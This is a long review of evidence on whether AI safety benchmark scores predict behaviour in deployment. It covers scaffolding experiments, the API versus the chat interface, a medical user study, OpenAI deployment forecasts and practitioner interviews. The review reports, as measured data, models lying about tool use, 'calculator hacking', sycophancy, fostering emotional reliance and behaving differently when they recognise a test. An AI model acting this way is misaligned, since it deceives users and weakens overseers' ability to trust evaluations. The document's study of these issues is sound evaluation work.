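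Longer reasoning did not cause the losses. On another set of 200 questions, five models' scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points when the models had to reason at length without splitting the question, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points. The wording of a scaffold's instructions did affect scores. Gringras gave all six models a chain of four calls and changed only what the instructions asked the model to review. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of the direct score. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, BBQ accuracy fell for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points for Llama 4.

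Two products that both run "a multi-agent system" may therefore differ more from each other than either does from the bare model. A small test on 50 BBQ questions supports this. DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in a version built with LangChain, a popular commercial framework, where the copies also received the original question. The information each model call receives is a better basis for deciding whether a score carries over than the scaffold's name.

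### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On the sycophancy questions, the average change under map-reduce was only 0.4 points, yet two models changed a great deal:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
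| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The percentages are the share of answers that did not simply agree with the user's stated views. The changes for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 under the map-reduce scaffold are 35.6 points apart, so a company that read only the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy, which is badly wrong for both models. Map-reduce also narrowed the range of scores across models from 11%–49% when they answer directly to about 30%–46%, which removed much of the difference that a buyer would have paid attention to.

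Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Each question begins with a description of the user, and some models copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions while others left them out. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when a sub-question mentioned any of these details and 60.3% of the time when none did. Opus copied them in about half of the questions and Llama 4 in about a quarter, which fits the direction of their changes. But DeepSeek copied them most often, in 58% of the questions, and lost only 4.2 points. Gringras came up with this analysis after seeing the results, so the explanation still needs to be tested in another experiment.

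### One number for a model's safety

Many buyers would like to combine such results into one safety score per model. To find out whether that would be reliable, Gringras calculated a generalisability coefficient, G, a statistic from educational testing. Examiners use it to ask how far a student's marks reflect the student and how far they reflect the particular questions and examiners. In general form, applied to models, it is

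G = lasting variance between models ÷ (lasting variance between models + variance due to the choice of test conditions)

The last term includes only variation that affects how models compare. A G of 1 means that another set of similar tests would separate the models in the same way, while a G of 0 means that the combined score contains no information about lasting differences between them.

Gringras estimates G, the share of variation in the combined scores that reflects lasting differences between models, at 0.251. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be worthless or very good, and six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell which. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide on a release from one combined number. That is sensible because the evidence is so limited, but the interval doesn't show that safety scores fail to carry over.

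He also finds that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in individual answers, and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some tests are harder for every model. When asked directly, models gave safe answers to 91% of the BBQ questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions, but a difference like that can leave the ranking of models unchanged. The scaffold's share is small partly because gains and losses cancel out, as they did for Llama 4 and Opus on sycophancy, so scaffolds can still matter for individual models. A company therefore can't use either percentage to predict what will happen to its own model.

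### How far to trust the scaffold experiment

*Safety Under Scaffolding* has a single author, Gringras, who built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The software could favour Opus in ways that are hard to see, such as how it phrases prompts or reads answers. When Gringras repeated the analysis without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear. He has published the code and says an independent team should replicate the work with software built using another model.

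He registered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which is still rare in AI safety research, and lists where he departed from the plan. In the one substantial change, he added a new set of sycophancy questions because the registered ones turned out to be factual questions about AI. He kept the old set as a comparison. The new questions came from a collection written by an earlier Claude model, and this could help or hurt Opus.

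The scoring method affected results as much as some of the scaffolds did. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras identified refusals by keywords. When he switched to an automated judge, as he had originally registered, four of five exploratory findings disappeared, reversed or shrank. In one of them, an apparent loss of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a gain of 3.6. A second judge agreed with the first on about 95% of a sample of answers. The three multiple-choice benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BBQ and sycophancy) don't depend on a judge, so their results are more reliable.

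The favourable result for ReAct comes from a scaffold that offered only a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text. Models called a tool in about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras has records. In the rest, ReAct was little more than an instruction to reason, which was unlikely to change safety much. An agent that reads web pages and sends emails meets material that a fixed question can't contain, and the experiment gives no reason to assume that the agent's safety would also stay within 2 points.

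### The chat window and web search

Most people use a model through a developer's app, even if they add no scaffold of their own. Researchers mostly test models through an API, which lets other programs send questions to the model. In August 2026, Encarnación and colleagues published an audit comparing the two for ChatGPT. They put 198 BBQ questions and 203 questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the ChatGPT website. On each, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses in total.

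| | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench accuracy | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Accuracy differed by only 2 to 4 points between the API and the website, and the difference on BBQ may have been due to chance. Search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy in every comparison, by almost 8 points for SafetyBench through the API. With search on, the website became more accurate than the API on that benchmark. Search can hardly help on BBQ, since the passage contains everything needed to answer the question. A company that tests a model without search and then releases it with search is therefore changing something that affects accuracy more than the interface does.

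Answers to the same question also varied between runs. The three runs disagreed on 6% to 21% of questions, depending on the benchmark and settings. On BBQ without search, two website runs disagreed on 10% of questions, while a website run and an API run disagreed on 13%. Most of the apparent difference between the interfaces was therefore randomness, and the interface added about 3 points. An evaluator who ran each question once could easily confuse randomness with an effect of the interface.

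Even where the score didn't change much, the API and the website responded differently. With search on, an average of only about 4% of the pages cited for a question appeared in both. On SafetyBench without search, 39% of the API's responses contained only the chosen answer, while the website nearly always added an explanation. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure the explanation, so a correct choice with a misleading explanation counts as a success, even though a user may act on the explanation.

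The model sometimes refused a question on one run and answered it on the next. Encarnación and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. The argument is sound in principle, but their evidence consists of six refusals to four BBQ questions, none of which asked for anything dangerous. Only a test with harmful requests would show how often asking again defeats a real safeguard.

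The audit covers one model family and one week, and the researchers used the website without logging in, so ChatGPT had no account history. They cite two studies that suggest larger differences in more realistic conditions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) found that logged-in users received answers that differed from API results on 13 prompts. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with two ChatGPT models and found that pushback and sycophancy differed between the API and the chat interface. The small effect found for single questions from an anonymous user probably shouldn't be assumed to apply to someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months.

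### Who is asking

Researchers can also test the claim that harm depends on who receives a reply. *Safe for Whom?* (2026) found that evaluators who didn't know how vulnerable the user was rated the same advice as safer than evaluators who knew.

Advice on fasting illustrates why. A plan to skip breakfast is harmless for most healthy adults but may be dangerous for someone with a history of anorexia. Suppose one user in ten has such a history and the chatbot gives everyone the same plan. Evaluators who see only the question and the reply would probably find no failures, while evaluators who know each user's history would count 10% of the replies as failures. In an app for people with eating disorders, they might count nearly all of them. The model behaves identically in all three cases, so better prompts or more of them wouldn't help unless the evaluators also learn who is asking.

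Evaluators who know that a user is vulnerable can still be wrong. They may become suspicious of harmless advice, and their ratings don't measure what happened to the user afterwards. But an evaluator who doesn't know about the user's anorexia can't consider the risk it creates. If a product has vulnerable users, that is a good reason to distrust a high score from evaluators who saw only the text.

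A model may also change its reply depending on who seems to be asking. Gringras cites IatroBench, a test that presents the same clinical case either as a patient's question or as a doctor's consultation. All five models with comparable results gave the patient less information than the doctor. A benchmark written only as patients' questions could therefore give misleading results for a product used by doctors, and vice versa. Whether less information is safer for the patient depends on whether she can see a doctor, which may not be in the prompt.

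The potential harm from a model also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark for teenagers built by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave less than good replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury. The researchers estimate about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, which has about 46,200 such interactions a month compared with 2,300 for Claude. These figures depend on assumptions about how often teenagers write to chatbots and are not counts of real harm. They estimate the total burden on the public, so they give a parent no reason to choose one product over the other.

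Yu and colleagues used an automated judge to grade the replies in this trial, and a human expert graded 30 of the same replies. The judge and the expert gave the same grade to 77% of them. They disagreed mostly when the expert inferred a meaning that the conversation did not state. Many teenagers talk about suicide in this indirect way.

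## Whether benchmark results predict what happens in use

The experiments on scaffolds and interfaces show how much a score varies when researchers change the test, but nobody in those experiments acted on a model's answer. Fewer studies have involved real users. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

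On usefulness, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up, although it made them 19% slower on complex tasks. On safety, they cite a study of models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company that wants a warm tone for its mental-health chatbot could make the same change without seeing the additional errors reflected in the score. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. That goes a little far, because the researchers counted these errors, and a better benchmark could presumably count them too.

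Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. This finding is compatible with an accurate benchmark, because a model that is safe 99% of the time will give about 3,000 unsafe replies in 300,000. To show that the benchmark was misleading, researchers would have to compare its failure rate with the rate in use, and Bengio and colleagues give neither.

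### The Oxford study of medical decisions

A randomised study led from Oxford makes a more direct comparison. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. For each one, they had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right step for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of these conditions counted as a success.

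Three groups could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions with no user involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
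| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone chooses the right step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right step about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. (If a third of chatbot users named one, those odds imply that about 47% of the control group did.) Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the illness was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

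Averaged over the three models, the success rate at identifying conditions was 95% for the model alone and 69% for the model in conversation. It was at most 34.5% for the user's final answer. The drop from 95% to 69% is partly due to what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

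The second drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In the end, users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. On the card that Raman and colleagues propose, the missing symptoms violate a task assumption and the poor choices violate an outcome assumption. A team could discover the missing symptoms by collecting real messages, but it would discover the poor choices only by asking users what they had decided.

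### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' success rate in each scenario. The model's score was higher than its users' in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several, the model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

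The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they didn't predict which illnesses people would misjudge. This finding is less certain than the gap itself because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on the bleed around the brain. With six questions, one lucky guess moves the score by 17 points, and noise of that size can hide a real correlation.

For the other test, a language model played the patient. In each of 300 conversations, it read a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right step 57.3% of the time, better than real people on both. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right step or none did.

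If simulated patients had been a good guide, a scenario ten points easier for them would also have been about ten points easier for people, giving a regression slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of step and between −0.17 and −0.01 for the conditions. The margins of error are wide because each slope was estimated from ten scenarios. Even so, a developer that relied on these simulations would have been too optimistic and would have learned little about where its users needed help.

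The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully or less fully. The models date from 2024, and a current one may ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first drop. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using those models will do better too. Three models are too few to test a ranking, because two unrelated tests would put them in the same order one time in six. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating a model's own success rate as its users' rate, but weak evidence about whether benchmarks help a buyer choose between models.

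*First, do NOHARM* (2025) makes a similar comparison with professionals. It pairs a medical safety benchmark with a randomised crossover study of 101 doctors, which compares each doctor's work with and without AI assistance. The researchers scored the doctors' written assessments and treatment plans for each case using the same expert criteria and automated grader they had used for the models. This removes one difficulty in the Oxford comparison with MedQA, where both the questions and the person answering them changed. However, the study still measures the quality of written plans, not what happened to patients.

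### Forecasts from a product's own traffic

A developer with an existing product can study its users without recruiting anyone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers did this for four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Before each release, they had the new model reply to earlier users' messages. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

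These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

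(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something.)

The researchers measure the error as a ratio:

error factor = larger rate ÷ smaller rate

The factor is 1.04 for lying about tools, about 1.6 for hate, 3 for emotional reliance and 21 for calculator hacking. Over three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only that would also get a high correlation.

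A tougher baseline is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It did beat the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will have them.

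The paper also compares an ordinary safety test with what later happened in use, which is rare. OpenAI's system cards report failure rates on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content, while the grader flagged 0.11% of its replies in real traffic for the same fault, about a sixtieth of the rate. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the prompts gave the right direction of change in seven, about as many as expected by chance, while the simulation gave it in 12.

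Three of the six misses involved extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test gave no direction. Without those three cases, the prompts were right in seven of ten and the simulation in nine. The sample is small and from one company, but it suggests that a saturated test is useless for detecting when a model has got worse, even if its scores once separated good models from bad ones.

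The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main problem, and a new forecast would show whether they are right.

The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then revised them after its release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found mistakes in the figures they were comparing their method with. Correcting these mistakes weakened their results, and they no longer present the method's advantage over Challenging Prompts as a confirmed finding.

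The same grader produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. If it misses subtle encouragement to self-harm both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The method predicts what the grader will flag, which only partly overlaps with what harms people. A sample of a million conversations is also likely to miss a disaster that happens once in ten million, so developers still need red teaming for such cases.

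Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to use real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in one comparison, models that often reasoned about how they would be judged respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. Failure rates in the tests did not carry over to real use, but models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better there. This gives some support for using such tests to compare models.

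### What outside evaluators lack

An outside evaluator has no access to ChatGPT's recent conversations. To see how much this matters, the OpenAI researchers repeated their forecasts with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which helps the grader tell a lie from a mistake. In categories that depend on that distinction, withholding the reasoning raised the error factor from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

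Public conversations are therefore good enough for a rough forecast. But only OpenAI can count what happens after release, so outsiders can't check their forecasts unless the company tells them the results. The findings also don't cover every product built on these models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic, and the API is how another company's chatbot would normally reach the model. That company could apply the method to its own records if it has enough of them.

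Agents are harder still to test, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' replies, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation can therefore look realistic to a model. The paper uses this method to make forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with the agents' later behaviour.

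### Field tests

In a field test, ordinary users use a system in something close to its normal setting. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks measure only immediate effects, such as whether a reply is accurate or toxic. They also want to measure later effects, including changes in users' habits and work. They suggest using red teaming to discover failures and field tests to measure how often those failures occur in regular use. In 2024, NIST announced a similar programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), that would combine model testing, red teaming and field testing.

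A newer plan is FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes two parts that FRAME is developing. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of people will use commercial AI systems remotely for set tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" will turn these records into regular indicators of how useful, awkward or resilient each system is. Organisations that sponsor the trials would share the results instead of each building its own tests.

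Schwartz and Waters use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and act on them, and they want to measure it instead of averaging it away. The Oxford results support this approach, since much of the loss there occurred between the model and its users. But FRAME's panels would work on substitute tasks where the real ones are too dangerous, and its indicators are meant to be comparable across organisations. A hospital using them would still have to check whether panel members behave like its patients. FRAME would in effect produce a general benchmark that includes people, which is probably a better starting point than testing the model alone.

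### Pairing scores with outcomes

Few published studies compare a safety score with what happens after deployment. The Oxford study used a test of medical knowledge and written scenarios, and OpenAI used its own prompts and its own product. A buyer cannot learn from either study whether a grade from a public safety benchmark such as AILuminate predicts anything about a different company's chatbot.

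A study of whether benchmark scores predict failures in use might start with ten models whose scores differ. The researchers would register a prediction for each model, and a company would then randomly assign consenting users to the models within the same product, with the same instructions and filters. Graders who didn't know which model had written a reply would count the failures. For a mental-health chatbot, the researchers would also record whether users in danger reached the crisis line. If the models ranked in the same order on the benchmark and in use, the benchmark would help the company choose a model. If the failure rates matched too, the benchmark could inform a release decision. Repeating the study in an unrelated product would test whether the scores carry over between deployments.

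The necessary sample size depends on how rare the failures are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 3,800 independent conversations per model. For rates of 20 and 30 in 100,000, typical of the OpenAI figures, they need about 390,000. Only the largest products have enough traffic for that. A smaller company could examine more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correct for the uneven sample afterwards, as the OpenAI researchers also suggest for rare failures.

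A company also shouldn't assign distressed users to a model it has good reason to think is dangerous, so a study like this would include only models that had already passed some minimum. Their scores would be closer together than those of all available models, which would make the benchmark less predictive among them. It could therefore perform poorly in the study and still be good at excluding the worst models.

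## What interview studies found about the use of public benchmarks

Many people who evaluate AI systems say they use benchmark scores more or less to rule out the worst models, and a benchmark that did only this would still be useful. Three teams of researchers have interviewed such people, including 19 in research, product and policy jobs, 12 who measure how AI systems treat social groups, and five who develop safety benchmarks. None of the teams watched anyone at work, so the results show only what people say they do.

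### Bad scores count for more than good ones

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 interviews from September 2024 with people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included a nurse, a venture capitalist and several doctoral students. Hardy and colleagues marked 521 passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the data instead of testing one chosen in advance.

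All the participants used benchmarks to compare models. One manager wanted to know whether a new version was better than the old one, and whether adding a feature had raised or lowered the score. A research scientist who builds safety benchmarks for a company said that when a score drops shortly before a release, colleagues look for the mistake, undo a change that went too far, or try to substitute another saved version of the model, sometimes late at night.

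Hardy and colleagues conclude that a poor score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good score was to qualify it. One engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. There is a good statistical reason to use scores in this way. In an invented example, a company considers 100 models, of which 40 would be safe enough in its product. A public benchmark passes nearly all of these, but it also passes many unsafe models that fail in ways its prompts don't cover:

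| | Pass the benchmark | Fail the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe enough in the product | 38 | 2 |
| Not safe enough | 36 | 24 |
| Share that are safe enough | 51% | 8% |

Before the test, a model has a 40% chance of being safe enough. That chance falls to 8% if the model fails and rises only to 51% if it passes. The company would be right to drop a model that fails, but it shouldn't release one just because it passes. These figures depend on nearly all the safe models passing. If only 24 of the 40 did, perhaps because the benchmark's judge flags frank medical advice, safe and unsafe models would pass at the same rate and the company would learn nothing from the result.

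The evidence that product teams use scores as a veto is weaker than the summary suggests. The "hammer blow" remark came from someone in research, and the safety scientist described repairs and delays rather than cancelled models. A software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. The researchers labelled only three passages as decisions about whether to use a model for a particular purpose, and 18 as comparisons of two models. For product teams, it may be more accurate to say that a bad score starts an investigation, which sometimes stops a model.

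### Better is not always good enough

The participants differed more over what to do with a good score. Researchers often aimed only to beat the previous best result, and one team leader said that an academic paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Participants in product and policy needed to know whether a model was good enough in absolute terms. One AI engineer described a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from these scores whether to rely on the models now or wait until they reach 95%. If human lawyers score 60%, the models may already be doing well.

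A policy researcher thought it was feasible to compare the risks of two models, but much harder to say how risky either one is, because people will use it in ways the benchmark doesn't reproduce. The safety scientist said he got nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a model based on a benchmark. He preferred to have test users try the model as well, as companies do with other products. He also avoided combining his results into one number, since one measure often improves while another gets worse.

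One interviewee's team built its own benchmarks because it defined safety by its company's policy, and a public benchmark with a different definition could not show whether a model complied. For example, if one company lets its assistant discuss drug doses with adults and another forbids it, the same reply would be safe at the first company and unsafe at the second. This is a good reason for a local test, but it does not show that safety depends on knowledge nobody can write down, because a company policy is written down. Passing such a test also does not show that the policy is strict enough, since a company could score perfectly on its own benchmark because its policy permits a great deal.

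Hardy and colleagues report that people in product and policy often found even internal benchmarks inadequate for important decisions. Participants were most satisfied when a benchmark's score closely matched what the system had to do. Speech recognition developers, for instance, still relied on word error rate.

The researchers use an existing theory of how new technology spreads to explain why people keep running benchmarks they distrust. According to the theory, people adopt a tool if they expect it to help them, find it easy to use, think that people important to them want them to use it, and have the necessary technical support. Public benchmarks met the last three conditions but often not the first. One doctoral student said that people use the well-known benchmarks because everyone else does, and the venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda.

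At least 16 of the 19 participants were men, and few had stopped using benchmarks altogether. The interviewers ended by asking for people's "biggest pet peeves or complaints with benchmarks", so it is hard to conclude much from the fact that 76 passages were about problems with existing benchmarks and eight were about benefits.

### Seven qualities of a useful measure

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on representational harm, which occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favorably than others or ignores it. For example, a chatbot asked for talented footballers might list only men. Between June and August 2024, the researchers held hour-long interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems such as chatbots and search engines for these harms. Six worked at large technology companies,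 three at startups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit.

The interviews covered every kind of public "measurement instrument", including benchmarks, datasets, automated tools and instructions for raters. The researchers had prepared a list of seven desiderata, or qualities that a good instrument should have. They based it on their own experience and checked it against published research on such instruments.

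| Desideratum | What it requires | Its part in participants' choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | The instrument measures what people think it measures | Everyone considered it, and rejected instruments that lacked it |
| Specificity | It fits the system, its uses and its deployment context | The same |
| Interpretability | People can understand the results | Usually came up only after the first two |
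| Actionability | People can act on the results | Usually came up only after the first two |
| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results, especially over time | A concern, but rarely affected the choice |
| Scalability | It can handle a growing workload | Mattered mainly for checks on live products |
| Extensibility | People can adapt it to other systems and contexts | Nobody mentioned considering it |

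Validity and specificity came first because the other qualities hardly matter without them. One participant examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained words about gender, so a faster or clearer version of the test would still have measured the wrong thing. Another participant worked on a workplace product and needed tests based on what people say at work, but the public ones used ordinary chat.

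Half the participants were uncomfortable with any public benchmark or dataset because a model might have been trained on it. Some who found a suitable one used it only as inspiration for a private version, according to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier account of the same interviews.

One participant raised a question about interpretability that product staff in the other study also asked. The participant said that after running an instrument "you end up with a number", and then have to decide when that number becomes a problem. Concern about actionability led some participants to put off measuring a harm if they didn't already know how to reduce it. That is understandable in a busy team, but it is more worrying because the harms nobody knows how to fix may go unmeasured.

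Participants seldom rejected an instrument for being unreliable, although published research has found many instruments unreliable. Harvey and colleagues suggest that participants had usually rejected an instrument for other reasons before they thought about reliability. Unreliability is also harder to notice than a mislabelled example, which someone can spot by reading it. Finding out whether a score is stable requires running the test several times, as the audit of ChatGPT did. Instruments that teams build themselves could be just as unreliable if the teams don't repeat the runs.

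The list of seven qualities probably shaped the answers, because when participants didn't mention one, the interviewers named it and asked whether it had caused trouble. They also asked about other issues, but it is not surprising that nobody suggested an eighth quality.

### Not useful, or useful but not used

The participants knew of many public instruments, but no more than two of them used the same one. Harvey and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. Some instruments aren't useful to a team because they measure the wrong thing or don't fit its needs. Others might be useful, but the team can't or doesn't use them.

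Much of this second kind of trouble has little to do with measurement. One participant's employer had promised customers not to send their data to outside tools. Another could use only datasets that met the company's licensing rules, and sometimes had to recreate an existing dataset. Others had no time to look for a dataset. One startup tested its product the way software engineers do. It wanted a few dozen cases that must never fail, and it wasn't clear how to get these from a large benchmark.

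The earlier account gives counts for some of these reasons. Four of the 12 participants needed their tests to give particular assurances about quality, three mentioned licensing or security, two mentioned company policy and two mentioned lack of time. One participant described pressure to build something new so that the company could claim it as its own.

These obstacles weaken a common argument against public benchmarks, because a company's decision not to use one isn't evidence that the scores fail to carry over to its product. The legal department may have rejected the licence before anyone looked at the questions. In that case, a more relevant test wouldn't help, but a version the company could run on its own computers might.

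To make instruments more useful, Harvey and colleagues want developers to define the harm explicitly before writing test items, and to publish typical results so that users know whether a score of 0.3 is high or low. To get more instruments used, they recommend open, modular designs that a team can run locally and adapt with its own data. After adapting an instrument, the team would have to check its validity and reliability again. They acknowledge that the more closely an instrument fits one context, the harder it may be to adapt to another.

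The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 suitable people and got one interview. They found the other 11 participants through professional networks, social media and referrals. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements, and some who took part couldn't answer every question. The researchers think their sample probably overrepresents people who had trouble with public instruments, and they make no claim about how common the trouble is.

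### Developers who do not use published benchmarks

When people who make benchmarks reject public ones, the reason can't be that they don't understand them well, as it may be for others. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. One was an academic working on mental health. The other four worked in industry, on evaluation methods, bias and toxicity, human well-being, and pluralism (the variety of people's values and views).

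The developers in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. They relied on internal evaluations, which one developer described as constantly adapting. They still saw a purpose for benchmarks in principle, but one developer said it was unclear what followed from a good or bad score, except that a company could announce that its product was fine. Another worried that benchmarks could give model developers false confidence.

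The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put his benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but still couldn't tell whether other companies had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. The mental-health researcher would have needed new data to update his, and such data were hard to get in his field. Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark, and the other four had no plans to.

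The one interviewee who updated his benchmark expected models to learn any published prompt during training, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset and planned for regular replacements. He and two others mentioned saturation as a common reason to retire a benchmark. Another concern was Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people target it.

The researchers had wanted to ask how developers respond when the meaning of harm changes. They had prepared invented cases for developers who had never seen this happen. In one, people in online eating-disorder communities start to call appetite suppressants "spicy water", and an existing benchmark misses the new phrase. A benchmark for the mental-health chatbot could go out of date in the same way. But the example is closer to a distribution shift than to a concept shift, because the new phrase refers to something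 people already considered harmful. The researchers may therefore have learned less about changing views of harm than they had hoped.

### Two readings of disagreement between raters

The developers also differed over what it means when raters label the same reply differently. The developer who mentioned expiry dates considered disagreement a defect, and said he had found serious disagreement even in much-cited image benchmarks, where the right label is usually obvious. The mental-health researcher also tried to remove disagreement, through the group discussions. The developer who worked on pluralism thought it reflected real differences of opinion, for example over what counts as a stereotype in Western countries and elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to include them.

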